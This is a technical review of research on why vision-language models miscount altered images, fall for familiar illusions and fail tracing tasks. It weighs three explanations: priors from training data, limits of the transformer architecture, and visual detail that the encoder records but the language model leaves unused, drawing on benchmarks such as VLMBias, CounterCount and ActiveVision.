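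Asking about the alteration directly hardly helped. When Vo and colleagues showed models a five-legged animal and asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models tended to say yes. They answered such questions correctly 25.11% of the time for altered images, compared with 100% for the originals.

Some of the low scores have other causes. VLMs have trouble counting the lines on even a normal Go board, as the BlindTest results for plain grids showed. The models also did worse on small details than on large ones, scoring 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.57% on shoe logos. This fits the idea that learned associations matter most when the view is poor, but a model that can't detect the logo will fail with or without them. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the benchmark require careful looking.

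Changing a count by only one also makes the errors harder to interpret. A model that misses one of a dog's five legs will answer "4" even without a learned association between dogs and four legs. But missed legs alone are unlikely to explain the errors on animals, because 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number. A model that merely had trouble detecting legs would sometimes have answered three or six.

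Newer models are less uniform. Vo and colleagues later found that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 30.72% and a bias rate of 57.36%. Most of its improvement came from chess pieces, which it counted correctly 84.72% of the time, compared with 4.76% for animal legs. Grok 4 had a similar bias rate, 54.32%, but an accuracy of only 17.71%, because it gave more wrong answers that differed from the expected ones.

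### What happens when the background is gone

High bias rates show that the models give the expected answer, but not that they do so because they recognise the subject. Animal legs may be hard to count. To test this, Vo and colleagues asked the same questions about the images without their original surroundings. They used a segmentation tool to isolate the part they were asking about in the photographs, and code to remove or substantially change the surroundings in the drawings.

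| Model | Accuracy before and after (%) | Bias rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 → 40.73 | 76.79 → 39.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59 → 42.54 | 76.63 → 39.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 → 39.65 | 76.62 → 32.74 |
| o3 | 18.50 → 35.25 | 74.81 → 34.64 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 → 32.54 | 73.66 → 28.47 |
| Mean | 17.05 → 38.14 | 75.70 → 35.12 |

When the researchers removed the surroundings but kept the question and the thing to be counted the same, accuracy rose by 21.09 points and the bias rate fell by 40.58. This is causal evidence because they made the change themselves. If the models had failed only because a fifth leg is hard to see, the change should have made little difference.

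Removing the surroundings may also make the legs easier to find, which would turn wrong answers into right ones, but only about half of the change was of this kind. By subtraction, answers that were neither correct nor expected rose from about 7% to about 27%, which better visibility can't explain. More likely, the models no longer recognised the subject, so they had no expected answer to give and had to count, which they often did badly.

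An experiment with hints points to the same conclusion. Vo and colleagues showed two of the models examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told them that the animal in the next picture had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. For o4-mini, the bias rate fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy reached only 8.30%, so the model had mostly stopped answering "four" but still usually gave the wrong number. The expectation of four legs had hidden a second problem, which shared training data about animals doesn't explain.

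### Right answers to famous illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal to people because the arrowheads at their ends point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. Web pages and textbooks that show the figure also explain that the lines are equal, so a VLM that recognises the figure can answer "they are the same length" without comparing them. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model compared the lines, or that it sees them more accurately than a person does.

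VLMBias tests this by altering six classic illusions: Müller-Lyer, Zöllner, Ebbinghaus, vertical-horizontal, Poggendorff and Ponzo. The altered versions look much like the originals but reverse the correct answer. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the altered version changes the lines but keeps the arrowheads. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and in the altered version the two circles really are unequal.

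On average, the models correctly answered 78.02% of the questions about the originals and 23.74% of those about the altered versions. Their overall accuracy was 50.87%, about what a model would score by either guessing or always giving the famous answer. The last column below shows how often each model gave the famous answer for the altered images, calculated from its accuracy because the questions were yes-or-no.

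| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on altered versions (%) | Famous answer to altered versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.16 | 26.52 | 73.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.68 | 65.91 | 34.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17 | 5.05 | 94.95 |
| o3 | 91.67 | 9.09 | 90.91 |
| o4-mini | 90.40 | 12.12 | 87.88 |

The first and last columns are almost the same for four of the models, which gave the famous answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the altered versions, but its answers didn't depend much on the alteration either. It usually reported the difference that people see, which is wrong for the originals and right for the altered versions. Web pages about illusions describe both how the figure looks and how it is actually drawn, so similar data could have taught different models different defaults.

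Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, had already used a wider range of figures. He took ten illusions and made a look-alike of each that contained no illusion, such as Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of very different lengths, or an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported most of the look-alikes as illusions. When Ullman added the phrase "in the following visual illusion" to the question, the three models reported all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. They also reported illusions in some of the plain control images. Five older open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, showed no clear pattern and did badly throughout.

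Ullman argues that the leading models match an image to similar ones from training. He used one set of images per illusion and scored the answers himself, so his test shows that the error occurs but not how often. The phrase about illusions also misled the models, so the second result is less surprising than the first.

### Recall or poor eyesight?

A model may miss an altered illusion because it recalls the famous answer, or because the difference is too small for it to detect. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes by making a control version of each image without the elements that produce the illusion, such as arrowheads or surrounding circles. They tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and required both answers to be right.

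| Model | Illusion: original → altered (%) | Control: original → altered (%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 → 4.45 | 96.55 → 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 → 20.90 | 92.07 → 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 → 27.55 | 88.97 → 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69 → 23.14 | 88.97 → 30.34 | 0.81 |

R is the fall in accuracy on the illusions divided by the fall on the controls:

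$$
R = \frac{|\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}|_{\text{illusion}}}{|\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}|_{\text{control}}}
$$

For GPT-5, the falls are 87.27 and 44.31 points, a ratio of 1.97. GPT-5 detected about half of the differences in the plain images but reported hardly any once the familiar figure was present, which is good evidence of recall.

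The evidence is much weaker for the other families. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about as much accuracy on the controls as on the illusions, and Qwen3-VL lost more on the controls. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory overrides the image, that memory and perception compete in Claude, and that Qwen is limited by its vision. R can't fully support this division, because Qwen3-VL got only 30% of the altered controls right and so had little accuracy left to lose when the illusion was added. Qwen3-VL might also recall the famous answer, but its trouble with the plain images would hide this.

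A prompt telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images of size illusions by 63.97 points, but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84.30 points. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 could see the differences all along. But a model that switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would also produce this result, so the prompt may have replaced one default answer with another.

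The newest study makes the evidence on Claude harder to interpret. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images of 25 illusions and varied how much the question gave away. Some versions reversed the elements that cause the illusion, so that the other line should look longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked for the physical fact, but often gave that answer when asked how the image looked, even after being told the truth. When it named one side with thinking turned on, 85% of its choices matched the side people would choose, and its choice generally switched when the elements were reversed.

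Claude must therefore have used details of the image, since recognising a Müller-Lyer figure doesn't reveal which way the arrowheads point. It may still have combined those details with what people write about the illusion, as Watanabe acknowledges. For several other figures, Claude seems to have answered from recognition alone. Watanabe made control images of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings by removing the cause of the apparent movement, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 still said that at least 94% of them appeared to move.

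Watanabe also reports that Sonnet detected real differences of 10% almost every time, but those differences were in control images. The study doesn't test whether Sonnet would notice a real difference inside a complete illusion, which is where GPT-5 failed. For the figures with equal lines or circles, the correct answer to the physical question was also the well-known answer to the illusion.

### CounterCount and a better baseline

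VLMBias makes it hard to separate the effect of expectations from poor counting, because some of its flags and boards require high counts and most of its changes alter a count by only one. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) provides a cleaner test. It has 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. Each pair contains an ordinary image and a copy in which only the number of one part is different, such as a giraffe with five heads or a cottage with three chimneys. Most of the counts are small, and the researchers checked every pair by hand.

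They also collected human answers to the same multiple-choice questions. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. Each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people who had passed a qualifying test, so one person would probably do slightly worse. Even so, people counted about as accurately on the altered images as on the ordinary ones.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) both scored higher on the altered images than either commercial model. Scores dropped in every family, though by different amounts.

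When the models erred on altered images, they chose the usual count about 77% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, one of which was the usual count, so random errors would have matched it only a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, the usual count still made up about 74% of the errors. Some edits changed the count by several, so missing a single part can't explain all of these errors.

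The models were also more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of the images with a part removed and for 22–36% of those with a part added. This makes sense if expectations fill in missing parts, since a leg that isn't visible in an ordinary photograph is usually hidden behind another.

The strength of the expectation depended on the subject. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the altered houses. Almost every insect has six legs, whereas houses vary in how many chimneys or windows they have. Insect legs are also thin and numerous, so part of the difference may be that they are harder to see clearly. Scores on flags also varied greatly with the design of the test. The models scored 78% on CounterCount's altered flags, where a typical change is a second red circle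 on the flag of Japan. Older models scored 9.25% on VLMBias, where they had to count stars and stripes.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the expectation. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. In VLMBias, however, writing the subject's name above the image lowered accuracy slightly, by 4.49 points. Vo and colleagues take this as a sign that the expectation comes from text, but captioned photographs could teach the same link between a name and a number.

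In a test similar to removing the background, Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. These changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than in VLMBias, possibly because models can still identify the animal from a sharp leg or feather. Warning the models that some images were altered had an effect of the same size, while people did equally well with or without the warning.

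CounterCount confirms that expectations cause many of the errors even when the counting is easy. But on average, the models still counted correctly in about half of the altered images, so they often answer from what the image shows rather than from an expectation learned from the web.

### Failures with nothing to recall

Expectations about familiar subjects can't explain every failure on VLMBias. Vo and colleagues also tested grids with a pattern they had invented, in which each cell contains circles or tally marks, with one in each cell at the edge and more towards the centre. They changed a single cell, for example by removing one circle, and asked how many circles or marks that cell contained. The models were right 22.44% of the time. In 43.45% of all answers, they gave the number that would have fit the pattern.

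No model could have memorised these grids from the web. Training on web images may still have taught the models a more general bias toward continuing patterns. But they may also have given the number that fits the pattern because they read the wrong cell, since nearby cells often contain that number, or because they miscounted, since it differs from the correct number by only one.

Models have even less to recall for BlindTest's line plots and Levental's random grids. The commercial models often miscounted how many times two random lines crossed, and no web page gives a usual number. A model may default to a particular number for such images too, but that would only determine its guess and wouldn't explain why it had to guess. Similarly, the Olympic logo may explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" for BlindTest's overlapping circles, but it doesn't explain why the model couldn't count them.

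Gaps in shared web data could contribute to these failures. Captions rarely mention how many times two lines cross, so none of the models would get much practice at counting crossings. This claim differs from the one about five-legged dogs because a lack of practice would explain why the models all do badly, but not why they would agree on a wrong answer.

### A common expectation without a common dataset

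The five models in VLMBias have bias rates within about three points of each other, but this does not prove that they learned from the same data. Any large collection of text or photographs would teach a model that dogs have four legs, so two companies could use entirely separate collections and still produce models that make the same mistake.

The design of VLMBias also makes agreement likely. All five models scored 100% on the unaltered images, so they had all learned the expectations that the altered images contradict. Three of the five come from OpenAI, so the narrow range reflects only three developers. Models with similar averages also differ widely on some tasks. GPT-4.1 counted the chess pieces correctly 9% of the time, and o4-mini 44%. Bias rates vary much more among the open models that Vo and colleagues tested, from 23.92% for Molmo-72B, which was trained to count, to 72.31% for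 Pixtral Large.

Vo and colleagues infer the source of the expectations from the models' answers, without examining any training data. They had little alternative for the commercial models, because the companies describe their data only by broad category. The answers also don't show whether a model learned the usual number from text, images or both.

A mistake found in only one collection of data would be better evidence that the models share training data. Suppose a widely copied web page gave the wrong number of stripes for a little-known flag. If GPT, Gemini and Claude all repeated that number when shown the real flag, they probably all learned it from the page or its copies.

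## The case for limits of the architecture

The models may also fail alike because their developers build them to a similar plan. As far as is publicly known, GPT, Gemini, Claude and the open models are all transformers. A transformer passes its tokens through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer a token can take in information from other tokens. Researchers have offered three reasons why models built this way might struggle with simple visual tasks:

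- The encoder processes the image once, without the question. This concerns how developers assemble current models, since they could run the same encoder again on a chosen part of the image.
- The model has to reason in words about continuous shapes and routes. This also comes from how developers assemble and train the models, because a transformer can produce image patches or other vectors as well as text.
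- When the model processes several objects together, their features can interfere, which psychologists call the binding problem. This comes closest to a limit of the transformer itself, because a transformer processes all the visual tokens in parallel.

Computer scientists have also proved limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can count or trace. These limits apply whatever encoder or training data developers choose.

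### Encoding the image once

With late fusion, a picture of a tangled rope produces the same visual tokens whatever the question. But encoding the image once loses nothing if those tokens already contain the rope's route. The language model can attend to any of them each time it writes a word, so it could use the tokens for one stretch of rope, write down what it found, and then use the tokens for the next stretch. Zhang and colleagues, who built the ActiveVision benchmark to test repeated looking, make the same point and conclude that whether models return to the image as they reason is a question about behaviour, not architecture.

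The order of the prompt also matters, because in most language models each token can use only the tokens before it. ActiveVision puts the question before the image, so in such a model the language model's layers can use the question when they process the visual tokens. Only the encoder processes the image without the question.

### Shapes and routes that are hard to put into words

A language model gets extra steps of computation by writing. Each new word enters at the first layer, and the last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a word. If the model writes that a rope "bends left after the second crossing", those words don't give the rope's exact position, so the model may start its next step from the wrong place. The model can still use the vectors it computed for earlier words when it processes later ones, so some visual detail can carry over without being written down.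 It is unclear how much does in practice.

Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision so that a short description of the image would not be enough to answer the question. Its 17 tasks fall into three groups. In the scanning tasks, the model counts things spread across the image, such as separate regions or the closed loops in a tangle. In the traversal tasks, it follows a maze, a chain of arrows or a curve, often listing the labels along the way. In the comparison tasks, it looks for copies of a template or for differences between two panels.

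The items have arbitrary positions, shapes and routes. Twenty scattered dots have twenty pairs of coordinates and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairwise relations, which no short summary can include. Many of the outlines are circles distorted by random waves, with a radius of the form

$$
r(\theta) = r_0\left(1 + \sum_k a_k \cos(k\theta + \phi_k)\right)
$$

where $\theta$ is the direction from the centre, $r_0$ is the radius of the original circle, and the program picks the sizes $a_k$ and offsets $\phi_k$ at random. No common word names the resulting shape. The routes are smooth random curves with dozens of bends.

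To make an item, a program draws the exact geometry and records the answer. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then repaints the drawing as a realistic photograph, turning tangled loops into ropes on driftwood and chains of arrows into stones linked by footprints. People answered 96.1% of the items correctly, so nearly all the recorded answers must still have been correct after repainting, despite any crossings the generator altered by mistake. The models saw only the repainted images, so their scores reflect the difficulty of the textures as well as that of the shapes and routes.

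The ActiveVision tasks are hard to capture in a short description, but a model could still write down twenty pairs of coordinates in a few lines. Zhang and colleagues accept that the tasks may need to become harder as models get better at describing images. Failure on ActiveVision therefore doesn't show that language holds the models back. They may instead be unable to read the coordinates from the image.

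### What ActiveVision found

Zhang and colleagues tested six models without tools, each at its highest reasoning setting, on five items per task. The scores were 10.6% for GPT-5.5, 8.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 5.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many items four of the models answered correctly in each group.

| Group | Items | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Mean of three people |
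|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 25 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 23.7 |
| Traversal | 25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Comparison | 35 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 85 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 81.7 |

The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, but comparisons between tasks are weak because each task has only five items. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, yet a model that could solve 30% of a task's items in the long run would still miss all five about 17% of the time. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for their overall scores overlap, running from about 5% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and from about 1% to 10% for Claude Fable 5.

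The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. On the counting tasks, the models tended to count too few, and they missed more as the true number grew. On the two tasks that involved naming the parts that differ between two panels, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference because it nearly always answered that there were none. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 83% of the differences, and Claude Fable 5 missed 88%.

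Three of the traversal tasks require an ordered list of steps as the answer. Zhang and colleagues pooled 18 runs of the models and checked how far each list stayed correct. Most lists went wrong within the first two steps, and none was correct to the end.

### Comparing, searching and following a wire

An earlier study, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025), had cleaner images, and models still scored low. It used three code-generated tasks to test whether models can combine evidence from distant parts of an image. One evaluator on the team scored between 99.5% and 100% on the main version of each task.

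In the comparison task, the model is shown an object made of two to six shapes and must determine whether the same object appears in a second image. The object still counts as the same if it has moved or turned as a whole, but not if one of its parts has shifted. In the search task, each shape in a grid has a label naming another shape, and the model must follow the labels for two to four steps. In the wiring task, the model must identify which component a wire from a given port leads to.

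| Task | Guessing | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing objects | 50% | About chance | About chance | About chance |
| Searching a grid | 9% | Well above chance | Well above chance | A few points above chance |
| Following wires of one colour | 14% | At most 27% | 27% | At most 27% |

The open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Gemma 3 and Molmo, did no better than chance at comparing objects and were at or near chance on the search task.

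In the search task, some models rarely look back at the image to check their work. After a mistake, about 30% of the time the next label names a shape that isn't in the grid. A person would notice and go back, but Berman and Deng saw no model do this. In the responses they read, Gemini's errors came from confusing a shape or label with a similar one nearby.

In the wiring task, Berman and Deng varied the wires' colours to test whether the models followed the wires at all. Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own colour, because it could then match the colours at the two ends. When all the wires were the same colour, this shortcut was unavailable, and each additional crossing cut the odds of a correct answer by about 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% for o4-mini and 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that traces wires but sometimes switches to another wire at a crossing would produce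 this pattern.

The open models showed no clear effect of crossings, so they may not have traced the wires at all. Two of them, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, have identical statistics for this test in the paper, probably because of a copying error. Berman and Deng regard the evidence on the three leading models as inconclusive because those models' accuracy was so low.

### When features of several objects interfere

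A person who glances at a green square and a red circle may report a red square. The brain has registered the colours and shapes correctly but combined them wrongly. A simple sum of features shows how this can happen. If a system represents a scene by adding one vector for each feature, then

$$
(v_{\text{green}} + v_{\text{square}}) + (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}) = (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}) + (v_{\text{green}} + v_{\text{circle}})
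$$

and the two scenes are indistinguishable. People avoid the error by attending to one object at a time. A VLM has separate visual tokens with codes for their positions, so it doesn't have to make this mistake, but it may do so when it combines information from many tokens at once.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested this account on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They began with a search task from psychology. The models were always right when they had to find a green circle among red ones, even with 50 other objects. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The number of objects alone can't explain this drop, since it made no difference when colour was enough to identify the target.

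Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted the groups of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features could report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most such groups, as the binding account predicts.

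Their counting results are harder to interpret. Accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six, close to the number people can count at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, but the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving a total, and identical objects are easy to skip or list twice. A fixed limit near five also fits poorly with BlindTest, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted up to nine circles perfectly when they didn't overlap.

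Splitting up an image should reduce interference. Campbell and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the model had to match pairs of objects by whether their colours and shapes were the same, showing the pairs either in one image or in separate images. With separate images, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% at naming all the features and from 91% to 99% on the puzzles. Claude solved all the puzzles either way. Gemini solved 56% with one image and 60% with separate images, so its main problem was probably something other than interference. Separate images may also give each object more visual tokens, which could help even if binding doesn't change.

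If the binding account is right, the weakness would affect any system that represents many objects at once with a shared set of features, not just transformers. It would also affect people when they only glance at a scene. Campbell and colleagues argue that shared features are useful because they let a model apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things. They suggest keeping these features and adding a way to process objects one at a time.

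Transformers can also learn to bind. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that VLMs track objects with internal indices based on position, and traced binding errors to failures of these indices. The architecture evidently allows binding but doesn't guarantee it.

### What a fixed number of layers can trace

Following a rope can be treated as a graph problem. Each stretch of rope between crossings becomes a point, linked to the stretch that continues it. The task is then to determine whether a chain of links connects the starting point to a given end.

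Without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can compute. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that computer scientists widely believe this class excludes deciding whether two points in a graph of any size are connected, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the problem for every graph.

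The limit concerns graphs of unlimited size, whereas a benchmark image has a limited number of crossings. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how large a graph a given number of layers can handle. Their construction doubles the length of the paths it has checked at each round. Write $B_\ell(i,j)$ for the statement that a path of at most $2^\ell$ links connects $i$ to $j$. Then

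$$
B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)
$$

Each round takes two layers, and 18 more layers set up the calculation and read out the answer. A graph of $n$ points therefore needs

$$
18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil
$$

layers. With 32 layers, there is room for seven rounds, enough for 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit is about two billion.

The construction makes generous assumptions. The transformer receives the graph as a complete table of which points are linked, along with $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. It attends only to the best-matching tokens. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a VLM can trace a rope, but it does show that the known limit on depth doesn't rule this out for ordinary pictures. The limit is irrelevant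 to BlindTest's two lines, which cross at most twice.

Writing out steps relaxes the limit further. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a proof that $T$ written steps are enough to carry out any circuit of size $T$. Merrill and Sabharwal show that it isn't enough for the number of steps to grow only logarithmically with input size. But GPT-5.5 used about 22,500 tokens per ActiveVision item, so a lack of serial steps is unlikely to explain its failures.

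Language models can also solve small problems of this kind when they don't have to read the problem from a picture. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and another in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. This suggests that much of the difficulty with a tangled rope comes from extracting the connections from the image.

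Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) argue for a stricter limit on vision encoders in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*. They claim that an encoder of fixed depth can't fully represent how rotations in three dimensions combine, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹. Computing the result of a long sequence of rotations is indeed hard for a fixed number of layers. But the encoder receives only the final image, which already shows the result of all the rotations, so the proof appears to rely on the difficulty of a computation that the encoder doesn't have to do.

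Their experiments don't clearly show that depth is the problem either. A simple linear rule was much better at predicting how the encoder's output changed after a single sideways shift than after a single rotation. Too little depth should cause trouble with long sequences of transformations, not with a single one. Even if the proof holds, it concerns rotation and doesn't directly apply to counting shapes or following lines.

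### What a fixed number of layers can count

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, studied whether transformers can count how often a given token appears in a text. If the model's vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are distinct tokens, the model can give each token its own direction, add up the vectors and read off the count. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap and the counts interfere with each other, much as features do in the binding problem.

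For deeper transformers, they prove that on some sequence of $N+1$ tokens the counting error is at least

$$
\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1}
$$

Here $m$ is the number of kinds of token, $d$ the length of the vectors, $H$ the number of attention heads and $L$ the number of layers. The constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $R$ cap the size of the weights and the input vectors, and the proof depends on these caps. For large models the bound is very weak. With 10,000 kinds of token and vectors of 4,096 numbers, $m^{1/d} - 1$ is about 0.00225. Even if the numerator were only 1, the bound would not apply to sequences shorter than about 890 tokens.

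Visual tokens also don't come in a fixed set of kinds, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly to images. If it did, counting identical circles should be easy, since there is only one kind of object to count. The harder part of that task is working out which visual tokens belong to which circle, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

Other proofs are more favourable to transformers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that they can express complicated conditions on counts, such as polynomial ones. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that the number of layers limits a transformer's ability to count items one by one, but that writing out the steps removes this limit under ideal conditions.

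Real models don't always meet those conditions. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason step by step, it still lost its place in long sequences and added tokens that weren't in them. Training also made a large difference. When four small language models had to answer immediately, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained on much more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, made much smaller errors than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

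### Uniform failure and its exceptions

Six models from three developers all scored below 11% on ActiveVision. An architecture that makes the tasks impossible could explain this, but so could a gap in the training of all six. Exact scoring also hides differences in ability. A model that gets each step of a route right 70% of the time completes six steps only 12% of the time, so a fairly capable model and a poor one could both score near zero.

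A strict architectural limit should hold for every model with the same basic architecture. But as with BabyVision's curves, some models succeed where others fail. On Berman and Deng's grids, o4-mini could do the search, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely beat guessing. These gaps might come from undisclosed differences in architecture or from differences in training.

Limits on depth or the number of objects should also matter less at the start of a route than at the end. But in ActiveVision, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two. They probably had trouble finding the start of the route or reading its direction, either because the encoder hadn't captured these details or because the language model didn't use them.

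## The case that models encode visual detail but do not use it

A VLM can miscount line crossings even if its encoder has captured each one. The language model still has to find the relevant visual tokens, compare them and turn the result into a word, and training may never have taught it to do this for such details. On this view, models from different companies fail alike because similar training leaves the same kinds of detail unused.

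If models encode visual detail but do not use it, a probe should be able to recover the right answer from the encoder's output on images where the model fails. Training the language model further while leaving the encoder unchanged should also remove much of the failure.

### Probes that solve BlindTest

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on Phi-3.5 and the small version of LLaVA-OneVision, the smallest open models in BlindTest. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate on both the two-circle and line-crossing tasks, whether they used the encoder's output or the projection layer's. Yet two of the smallest models in BlindTest had done little better than guessing on line crossings. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in decoding the visual information into words.

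This is strong evidence that small gaps do not disappear inside patches. These encoders record whether two circles touch, even though hardly any captions mention it.

The VLMBias paper reports that a probe trained to count animals' legs was 95.26% accurate. The commercial models in that study got almost all of the altered animals wrong, but only the companies can run a probe on those models, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

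The BlindTest images are also very uniform, so a probe trained on many line plots can learn what distinguishes them. The probe's success doesn't show that the encoder captures the route of a tangled rope.

### From the encoder to the answer

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, traced visual information through the model by training probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projection layer and the language model, then comparing the probes' results with the written answer. For each image, they averaged all the vectors at a given stage into one. The counting task used computer-generated scenes with one to four objects, and the position task used computer-generated scenes with one object left of, right of, above or below another. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

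| Task (accuracy, %) | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting to four | 25.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position | 25.0 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For dog breeds and counting, nearly all the loss occurs in the language model. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training that joins the language model to the encoder. Only 0.17% of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concern dog breeds, so the model had little chance to learn which visual details go with which breed.

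Relative position shows the opposite pattern. Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* does, but their own results count against that explanation. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the position questions correctly, while the probe on its encoder reached only 50.5%. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, so general knowledge didn't supply the answers. The LLaVA model must have obtained the positions from the encoder's output, even though the probe missed them.

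Averaging is the likely reason, because it mixes the vectors for the left of the image with those for the right. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) also uses averaged-vector probes, on 14 encoders including those of Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, so low scores from those probes don't prove that the information is missing.

A language model can also do visual processing that a linear probe cannot. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) weakened the visual features in three VLMs built on CLIP by limiting how much context each part of the image received from the rest, and the language model largely made up for the loss. This suggests that language models don't generally neglect visual information, so the explanation is incomplete without an account of which details they leave unused.

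*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own encoders on six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one photograph that corresponds to a marked point in another. The VLMs often scored close to chance, although the encoders' vectors were good enough for the tasks. The VLMs' multiple-choice answers also resembled those of models given no image. This suggests that when a VLM doesn't use what its encoder recorded about a dog's legs, it may rely on a language prior and answer four.

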